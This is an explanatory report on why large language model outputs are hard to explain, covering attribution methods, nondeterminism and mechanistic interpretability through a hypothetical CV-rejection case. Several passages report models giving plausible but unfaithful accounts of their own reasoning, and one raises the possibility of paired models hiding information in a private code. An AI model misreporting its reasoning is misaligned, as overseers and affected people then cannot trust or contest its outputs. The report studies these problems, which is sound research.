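# Obstacles to explaining large language model outputs: model complexity, data bias and privacy

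## What counts as a faithful explanation of a language model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and organisations use them to summarise records, draft letters and sort applications. People affected by an output may want to know why the model produced it, as may regulators and the engineers who have to fix it. Researchers call the attempt to answer this question explainability or interpretability, often using the two words as synonyms. A model will write an explanation on request, but finding out whether that explanation is correct is much harder, partly because of how the model generates text.

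### From prompt to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it picks a special marker that ends the response.

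A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are one token. The program replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which combine them with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from text to text. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and some models have trillions. While the model answers a question, the weights stay fixed and only the text so far and the activations change.

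Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses where people or other models preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. The checkable problems are especially useful for teaching a model to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer.

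No one writes down rules for a language model's task, as programmers do for ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, draws this contrast and adds that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood". Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that may come to associate professors with men if it encounters sentences like "The professor said that he" often enough. Because no programmer wrote that association, it can't be traced to a line of code.

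### One rejection, four questions

In a hypothetical case, an employer hiring a warehouse manager has several hundred applications. For each one, a program prompts a language model with the job advert and the CV, and instructs it to answer "advance" or "reject". One applicant has nine years of experience and an eighteen-month gap between jobs. For this CV, the model assigns a probability of 0.62 to "reject" and 0.38 to "advance". The program randomly samples "reject" from these probabilities, and the applicant asks why they were rejected.

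The rejection was partly bad luck, since the same CV would have gone through on about 38 runs in 100. An explanation can account for the 0.62 probability of rejection, but nothing in the CV explains why this particular run ended in rejection. The employer could remove the luck by always taking the more probable word. If the model writes a chain of thought first, that reasoning may have nearly settled the word by the time the model reaches its verdict, so the explanation has to cover the whole text.

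Even without that complication, "why?" can mean several different questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) formally define three of them in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on an input *x*, which here can be the probability of "reject". Feature attribution scores each part of the input, *x*ᵢ, by its influence on *f*(*x*), and so can measure how much the line with the gap mattered. Component attribution scores parts of the model, such as units or layers, and so concerns what the model computed. Training-data attribution scores each training example, and might give high scores to many pieces of recruitment advice that treat gaps as a warning sign.

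Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for all three rely on the same few techniques. A researcher can remove something and see what changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change, or fit a simple linear formula that imitates the model. But the communities that developed the methods have worked mostly separately, and an answer from one kind of method can't replace an answer from another. If we knew that the gap raised the probability of "reject", we still wouldn't know whether the model computed something like "unreliable" or something like "has probably been raising a child". Even if we knew both, we wouldn't know which texts the association came from.

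The applicant probably cares most about a fourth question, which is whether the decision was justified. None of these scores can settle that.

### Plausible, faithful, justified

Suppose the employer passes the applicant's question to the model, which answers that the applicant has no experience of managing a budget. The advert asks for such experience and the CV doesn't mention any, so most recruiters would accept the reason. An engineer then adds a line to the CV about running a large budget, and the probability of "reject" stays at 0.62. When the engineer removes that line and changes the dates so that the gap disappears, the probability falls to 0.21.

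The stated reason was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated the two properties: a plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the process that produced the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this distinction. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, uses a separate term, truthfulness, for whether an explanation agrees with the input and with outside facts. The budget explanation shows why checking facts doesn't help much: the CV mentions no budget, but that isn't why the model favoured "reject".

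This is unsurprising, because the model writes the reason by predicting more tokens, with the word "reject" now part of the preceding text. The later tokens can draw on activations from the earlier ones, so the stated reason may be correct, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point about systems that learn to explain by imitating explanations written by people. Such training aims at plausibility and does not ensure faithfulness. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

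People also can't detect the problem by reading carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, a tool could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them distrust the wrong answers, but the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached any of its answers. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour, as it did when the engineer edited the CV, and researchers have developed numerical tests based on this idea.

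The definition doesn't fully settle what such a test should establish. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves asked what a model's "reasoning process" is and how anyone would compare two of them. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that were, and treating the difference as unfaithfulness. This is easier to measure, but it is a weaker requirement. "The gap counted against you" would pass even if nobody knew how the model had interpreted the gap. That may be enough for the applicant, but probably not for an engineer who wants to stop the model from penalising parents.

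So it makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for what use, rather than whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reached the same view by a different argument. They argued that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so someone can always find an input on which the two disagree. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and wanted standards for when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

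Some systems come close to the ideal. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need a heart specialist the same day. The clinic adds 1.0 for an abnormal heart tracing (ECG), 1.0 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65, subtracts 1.0 for a clear cause outside the heart, and refers anyone who scores 2 or more. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 while the troponin test is pending and 2.5 if the result is raised. The nurse explains the referral as "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated". Anyone can check this explanation, because those two findings alone add up to 2.

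The clinic then switches to a chatbot, and a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues wrote this dialogue themselves, so it isn't evidence of how often real models are this evasive. It does show that the clinic can no longer use a stated reason to predict how the system will behave when the facts change, as it could with the score. Somebody has to rerun the model to find out whether the chatbot's reason holds.

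Even a completely faithful explanation wouldn't make the rejection fair. A justification gives reasons that would make a decision acceptable, whether or not they caused it. If the job required a safety certificate that the applicant lacked, the employer could justify the rejection even if the certificate had not affected the model's output. "The gap raised the probability of rejection" is a faithful explanation but a poor justification. Herrera gives explanation two roles that roughly follow this distinction, an epistemic one (letting people understand and examine a system) and a moral one (letting those affected contest a decision or hold someone responsible for it). Legal rights to an explanation tend to serve the moral role. But the roles depend on each other. An applicant who relies on an unfaithful explanation to contest the budget point is arguing against a reason that had no effect.

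### What the explainer can reach

The engineer could test the explanation only because they could run the model. The applicant cannot test it, because they have one word of output and no way to try again.

An auditor needs only chat access, known as black-box access, to edit the CV and resubmit it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an auditor needs, and uses hiring to show how well this kind of test suits AI. An auditor can run a model on the same set of applications as often as they like, whereas testing human recruiters this way would mean assembling everyone involved, giving them the applications and watching them decide.

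Testing an explanation by changing the input may take many runs, though, because each run returns a verdict and not a probability. Suppose that deleting one line of the CV moves the probability of "reject" from 0.62 to 0.58. If the provider also returns token probabilities, two queries are enough to measure the change. A tester who can only count verdicts would need roughly 1,200 runs of each version before a difference that size was two standard errors from zero. The provider may also update the model without notice during the test.

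Researchers who have a model's weights can study what it computed by following the activations, altering them and seeing whether the output changes. Much of the field assumes this kind of access. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 24 methods, 14 of which need access to the model's internals. Researchers applied most of the 24 to BERT, GPT-2 or T5, which are old and small by present standards. Many companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through an interface, so outsiders can't use methods that need the internals on those models.

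Tracing an output to its sources also requires access to the training data, and papers differ on whether "white-box" access includes it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term for access to weights, activations and gradients (the sensitivities that training relies on) and puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include training data in white-box access. It is therefore safer to ask exactly what an investigator has access to.

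Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which rents the model, can examine its prompts and logs. The provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, so they argue that its conclusions must be less confident. The employer in the CV case is in the firm's position, which they consider the most common one. Their ranking of these positions seems right for questions about what a model computed or where it learned something. It is less convincing for questions about which parts of the input mattered, because an outsider who can run an unchanged model enough times has direct evidence of cause and effect.

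### Complexity, bias and privacy

Wider access would still leave three obstacles. The computation is too large for a person to read, because the model uses billions of weights to produce a single word. The model may have learned from its training data to treat some applicants worse than others, and the reason it gives may omit this. An explanation detailed enough to be faithful may also expose private information about the applicant or the people whose documents the model learned from.

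Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, divide the field into explanations of particular outputs and studies of a model's inner workings, and name bias and opacity among the problems that limit the use of these models in safety-critical work. Palikhe and colleagues sort methods by model architecture, and list the lack of ground truth for checking explanations alongside computational demands and bias. The position paper *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* warns of baseless explanations and notes that interpretability can be used to expose, fix or exploit bias and privacy problems. Yang, Some and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive survey on integrating large language models with knowledge-based methods*, list interpretability, bias and privacy as challenges in using language models.

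Such lists seldom include measurements of how one obstacle affects another, and the effects could be large. For instance, tracing the rejection to particular training documents might reveal where the model's treatment of career gaps came from but also show the applicant a stranger's CV.

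## Can an output be explained by the parts of the prompt that produced it?

The engineer in the CV case found that the career gap mattered by changing the dates and seeing the probability of "reject" fall. Feature attribution automates this test. A program splits the prompt into tokens, phrases or sentences, deletes or replaces some of them, and runs the model on the altered prompt. It then converts the changes in probability into a score for each part.

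The simplest version deletes one part at a time and uses the drop in the output's probability as that part's score. It takes one run per part, plus one for the full prompt, but it fails when parts contain the same information. Suppose the CV's summary mentions a career gap and the job dates show it too. If either one is enough for the model to reject the candidate, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the gap caused the rejection.

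### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with overlap by testing each part in every possible combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the *n* parts of the prompt, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of "reject" when the prompt contains only the parts in a subset *S*. The score of part *i* is

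φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change that part *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. So the score is the average change that *i* makes, over every order in which someone could build up the prompt.

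Suppose a second applicant's CV contains two phrases that matter, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Phrases in the CV | Probability of "reject" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| "Ten years' experience" only | 0.20 |
| "Two-year career gap" only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding the experience phrase lowers the probability by 0.10 when it is the only phrase and raises it by 0.10 when the gap phrase is already there, so its Shapley value is ½(−0.10 + 0.10) = 0. Adding the gap phrase raises the probability by 0.20 without the experience phrase and by 0.40 with it, so its Shapley value is ½(0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30. The two values add up to 0.30, which is the total rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.60. Deleting one phrase at a time would give scores of 0.10 and 0.40, which add up to 0.50, more than the total rise.

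Mentioning the experience made this applicant's rejection more likely, but it would have helped somebody without a gap. The zero is a correct average, but the applicant would probably take it to mean that the experience made no difference.

Reporting the interaction fixes this. The probability of 0.60 breaks down into 0.30 with neither phrase, −0.10 for the experience, +0.20 for the gap and +0.20 for the combination. With two phrases, this breakdown is no shorter than a list of the probabilities, since both take four numbers. It is shorter for long prompts if only a few combinations matter, which seems to be common. *SPEX* (2025) describes a way to search for influential combinations without trying them all. In one text of 128 sentences, the method identified the three sentences that people had marked as relevant.

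SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input of 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so the researchers trained a set of trees to imitate the language model and extracted the combinations from the trees. The resulting formulas predicted the model's outputs on newly masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than formulas with one score per part. The paper also cites an earlier finding that formulas built from the scores of SHAP, the most popular software for estimating Shapley values, could do worse than guessing the average output every time.

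### The cost of trying every combination

Twenty phrases have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, so at one second per run, explaining a single rejection would take twelve days. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that it would take far longer if the program reran the model whenever a subset came up again, instead of storing the result. With twenty phrases, this would multiply the number of runs by twenty.

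Most programs therefore take a sample. One method adds the phrases one at a time in a random order, records each change, and averages over many orders. *TokenSHAP* (2024) applies similar random sampling to the tokens of a prompt. Sampling introduces error. In the two-phrase example, any single order gives the experience a score of −0.10 or +0.10, although the true value is 0. The standard error is 0.02 after 25 random orders and 0.01 after 100. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments, with the variance of the estimates falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples.

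Kernel SHAP, the standard method in the SHAP library, makes better use of each run. It picks subsets at random and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, so every run helps estimate every score. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed the odds of picking each subset. They proved that the number of runs then needs to grow only about as fast as *n* log *n*, and their errors were about half those of the library's own version. However, the guarantee covers the fit of the whole formula and the average error across the scores, so the estimate of a phrase's small true score can still be far off relative to its size.

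Another shortcut is to vary only a few neighbouring phrases at a time and leave the rest in place. With a window of three, twenty phrases need at most 18 × 8 = 144 runs. Naudot and colleagues showed that the resulting scores may no longer add up to the total change, and that two phrases with identical effects can get different scores. The window also misses interactions between phrases that are far apart. If the experience is on the first line of a CV and the gap is on the last, the program never tests a version that lacks both.

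Anyone with the model's weights can use gradient methods, which leave the prompt intact. The gradient measures how fast the output's probability changes as a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, changes slightly. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that for a one-word output, one forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every token. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the probability of "reject" is already 0.99, changing an embedding slightly may barely affect it, even though removing the phrase would change it a lot.

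Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline *b* to the actual input *x*:

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

These scores add up to the total change, as Shapley values do. But the method needs many passes through the model, and the scores depend on the choice of baseline.

### From one word to a whole answer

A one-word verdict is easier to explain than a long answer, which has hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. For long answers, Wu and colleagues describe scoring every word of the prompt against every word of the answer. A 200-word prompt and a 300-word answer would produce 60,000 scores. Averaging them gives one score per prompt word, but the average can mislead because words like "the" and "is" often get larger scores than the nouns and verbs that carry the meaning. Researchers can rescale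 the scores first, but the result then depends partly on how they do it.

Each token also depends on the ones before it, which complicates testing. Suppose the model writes "the two-year gap is a concern" before it writes "reject". If a tester deletes the gap from the CV but keeps that sentence, the deletion may have little effect on "reject", because the sentence still mentions the gap. If the tester lets the model write a new answer, the text will be different, and the tester has to decide how to compare the two.

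Researchers have tried several ways to measure how parts of a prompt affect the answer. Butler and colleagues kept the original answer and measured how probable it remained after they masked parts of the prompt. Wu and colleagues object to such measures because a model can express one meaning in many ways, so the original wording may become less probable while the meaning stays the same. Naudot and colleagues let the model answer again and used a second model to rate how similar the two texts were. This allows for paraphrase, but it may rate a rejection letter and an offer letter as similar because they can share most of their words. No single score is right for every case, because an applicant might be asking about the answer's verdict, its tone or one claim in it.

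Deletion also creates prompts that nobody would write. A CV with half its phrases missing may look like a careless application, so the measured change reflects both the lost information and the model's reaction to odd text. This problem affects Shapley values more than one-at-a-time deletion, because most subsets lack many phrases. A tester can substitute neutral phrases instead, but then the score depends on the substitutes.

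### The same prompt can give different answers

Shapley's formula assumes that *v*(*S*) is a fixed number, but an estimate from sampled text changes from one run to the next. In the two-phrase example, the probability with experience alone is added when calculating the experience's score and subtracted when calculating the gap's score. If the program measures it twice and gets 0.20 and then 0.23, the two scores add up to 0.285 instead of 0.30. Reusing the first measurement restores the sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is in use.

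The variation often remains even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was run 1,000 times at temperature zero through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

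This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. So the employer could get a different explanation for the same CV because the server was busier.

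Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a separate speed test, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors also affected the responses. The problem was worst in models that write a long chain of thought, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different reasoning.

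The damage to attribution scores seems modest when the output is short. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reran its measurements five times on 3,270 prompts, deleting one segment at a time. The open models gave identical scores each time, and most of the noise among company-hosted models was in two GPT models. In a financial application, *Shapley in Context* (2026) found that rankings were very stable when the scores were well apart and changed a little when they were close. An employer could therefore be fairly confident that an employment gap scoring 0.30 mattered more than a hobby scoring 0.02, but shouldn't rank a segment scoring 0.05 above one scoring 0.04.

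### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even exact scores may not answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

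Suppose two models each predict the probability of rejection from one input, years of experience. Both give 0.30 at zero years and at ten years, but at ten years the probability is falling in one model and rising in the other. With zero years as the baseline, completeness requires the score to be 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 in both models. An applicant with ten years' experience therefore can't tell from the score whether an eleventh would help.

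Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any score, it contains a model that has both, because the model's output can vary as needed between the input and the baseline. A test based only on the scores therefore can't be reliably better than random guessing. Its worst-case true positive rate and worst-case true negative rate add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

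The theorem assumes that the user knows nothing else about the model, that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the inputs vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. Neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply, but purely linear models are not, and the usual methods work on those. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the question concerns a small enough change. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are wrong for any particular model.

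Deleting a phrase fits these assumptions poorly, because the phrase is either there or not. The theorem applies more directly to Integrated Gradients on embeddings, and few applicants will ask about a slight change to an embedding. It doesn't prove that nobody can attribute a language model's output to its prompt. Still, a score summarises many comparisons, and the summary may not show the one the applicant cares about, as with the zero for experience.

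The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks, none of them language models, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

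They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. This is reliable but can take many runs. In their example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, whether small changes to the input affect the output.

### Counterfactual explanations of prompts

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ask the narrower question of which parts of the prompt, if hidden, would stop the output from having some property, such as toxicity. They run the prompt several times, and a separate classifier checks each output for the property. Then they mask one word at a time with underscores and repeat the runs. If masking a word brings the rate of outputs with the property below a chosen threshold, that word is an explanation.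 The program also tries combinations of words and keeps only those in which every word is needed to get below the threshold. The method handles long and variable answers by reducing them to one rate, but someone has to choose the property, the classifier and the threshold.

One test used a ten-word headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. Two small models, from the LLaMA and OLMo families, each wrote ten news stories from it, and the classifier labeled eight of each model's stories right-leaning. With OLMo, masking "Trump" cut that count to zero, and masking "to" cut it to one. Across three kinds of task, the program, which returned at most five explanations per prompt, found between 2.4 and 5 on average.

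With only ten runs per masked prompt, some words can appear to matter by chance. If a headline led to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and no word mattered, a masked version would still produce four or fewer right-leaning stories in ten runs about one time in six. A ten-word headline would then yield one or two false explanations on average. But the words that came up most often do seem to have an effect. When Goethals and colleagues gave OLMo 100 new headlines rich in those words, it wrote right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Topic could account for part of that difference, but replacing the words with synonyms, which largely keeps the topic, lowered the rate to 31.4%.

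The method finds nothing when a model behaves in a certain way whatever the prompt says. If the employer's model rejected nearly everyone, no edit to the CV would explain it. (Testers also use such edits to look for discrimination, by changing a name, for instance.)

### Several explanations can be equally good

In the two-phrase example, suppose the employer wants to know what would bring the probability of "reject" below 0.55. Deleting the gap would lower it to 0.20, and deleting the experience would lower it to 0.50. Both explanations are true, even though the experience phrase has a Shapley value of zero. If the threshold were 0.50, only deleting the gap would be enough.

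Other disagreements are just sampling error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated runs of one SHAP procedure, on one model and one case, can rank different features at the top, even when the model refuses credit with high confidence. Measures based on the size of the scores can miss this, because they may look stable while the top features change. More samples should reduce this disagreement, but an applicant who receives only one list of features cannot see it.

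Models that predict equally well can also have different explanations. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, trained five types of model on 10,000 credit scores simulated from a known formula with four inputs. All five had low error, and their Shapley values ranked credit inquiries first and length of history second, but two of the models reversed the order of the other two inputs. Li proposes combining a set of explanations that are about equally faithful, which improved predictions of outcomes such as which customers would leave. "Faithful" here means true to the patterns in the data. This suits a bank that wants to know what predicts default, but an applicant rejected by a particular model needs to know what that model did.

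Correlated inputs make such disagreements hard to avoid. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across similar models at the same time. Its test on a small language model used attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token. After slight random changes to the model, 88% of neighbouring word pairs swapped rank in more than a tenth of the variants. After the much smaller changes made by ordinary further training, 14.5% did. The proof doesn't cover attention weights, so these results illustrate the problem more than they test the theorem.

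*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. For the first CV, that would mean giving the summary line and the job dates a single score as "the career gap", which would not show which of the two mattered more.

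## How much of the model's internal computation can be traced?

The engineer learned from editing the CV that the career gap affected the model's verdict, but not whether the model associated the gap with unreliability or with raising a child. Finding that out requires examining the model's computation between the prompt and the verdict, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

Tracing the computation requires access to the weights, but the weights alone explain very little. If the employer's model were Llama 3.1 405B, an auditor who read one weight per second would need almost 13,000 years to finish. The model also performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so producing the word "reject" takes about 800 billion operations. The auditor could confirm that every operation was correct and still not know why the probability was 0.62. Anthropic has complete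 access to its Claude models, yet its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### Superposition

A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs a single number. If one neuron tracked career gaps and another tracked budgets, an engineer could read their outputs directly, but researchers have repeatedly found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

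The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across several neurons. Here is how two neurons could represent three concepts from a CV:

| Concept in the CV | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 1 | 0 |
| Budget experience | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Forklift licence | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the number in that concept's row and adds the results. If the CV mentions only the gap, the totals are 1 for the gap and −0.5 for each of the others, so treating negative totals as zero gives the right answer. If the CV mentions the gap and the budget, their patterns add up to neuron values of 0.5 and 0.87. The gap and the budget each score about 0.5 and the licence scores about −1, so the answer is still right, but the signal is weaker. If the CV mentions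 all three, the patterns cancel out, every total is zero, and the network detects none of them.

So the scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. An engineer who looked only at neuron A would see −0.5 whether the CV mentioned the budget or the licence, and couldn't tell which. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more patterns that barely interfere with one another.

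### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *h* at one layer. The SAE converts each *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then uses *f* to build a copy *ĥ* of the original activations. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

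The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many entries of *f* at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *f* is called a feature. In the example above, a successful SAE would recover the three features from the two neurons. A person or another model then labels each feature after reading the passages where it is most active.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main models, and found tens of millions of features, as Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reports. With such a set, the engineer could check whether a feature for parenthood is active when the model reads the gap, then turn that feature down and see whether the verdict changes. (Researchers have tried to reduce bias in a similar way.)

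The main failure is that the copy leaves out a lot. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a researcher replaces a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's copy, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that such conversions are difficult because the curve relating computing power to performance is hard to determine. Still, the missing part could easily include whatever the model computed from the gap. Following a computation through the network requires SAEs at several layers, and Bushnaq warned that this could degrade the model further.

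### Attribution graphs

A feature can be active without affecting the output, so researchers use attribution graphs to try to identify which features affected it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025.

Researchers first train a stand-in for the model's neurons, built from sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the neurons contribute to later layers. For a particular prompt, they then hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. They also hold fixed the stand-in's error, which they add back so that the final output matches the original model's.

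With these fixed, the input to feature *t* is a sum of terms *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens and the errors. The researchers draw these terms as arrows in a graph, delete the weak ones and group similar features. Finally, they turn some features up or down in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

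The best-known example of this tracing is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph of its computation had two main paths. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

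The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This explanation is plausible and justifies the answer, since the method is valid and does give 95. But it isn't faithful, because the graph shows that the model used a different method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them in whatever way improved its predictions.

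In their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured a small part of the computation, and it took hours of human work to understand a prompt of a few dozen words, which is much shorter than a CV. The method also freezes the attention pattern, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the gap. The attention pattern may be part of the reason the model gave the gap so much weight and the applicant's nine years of experience so little.

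### Natural language autoencoders

SAEs and attribution graphs both produce output that takes an expert to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use language models to translate activations into ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector *h* (the list of numbers at one layer for one token) and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. The pair trains to minimise the average of

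‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in this form. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstruction score rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means a perfect copy.

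A description can score well without being true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, hiding information in the choice or order of words. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

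The researchers also tested whether the NLA's descriptions identify causes of the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the rebuilt activations to the model's own. The change worked only about half the time. When it did, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and usually chose "mouse" or "house". Some of the lines were garbled.

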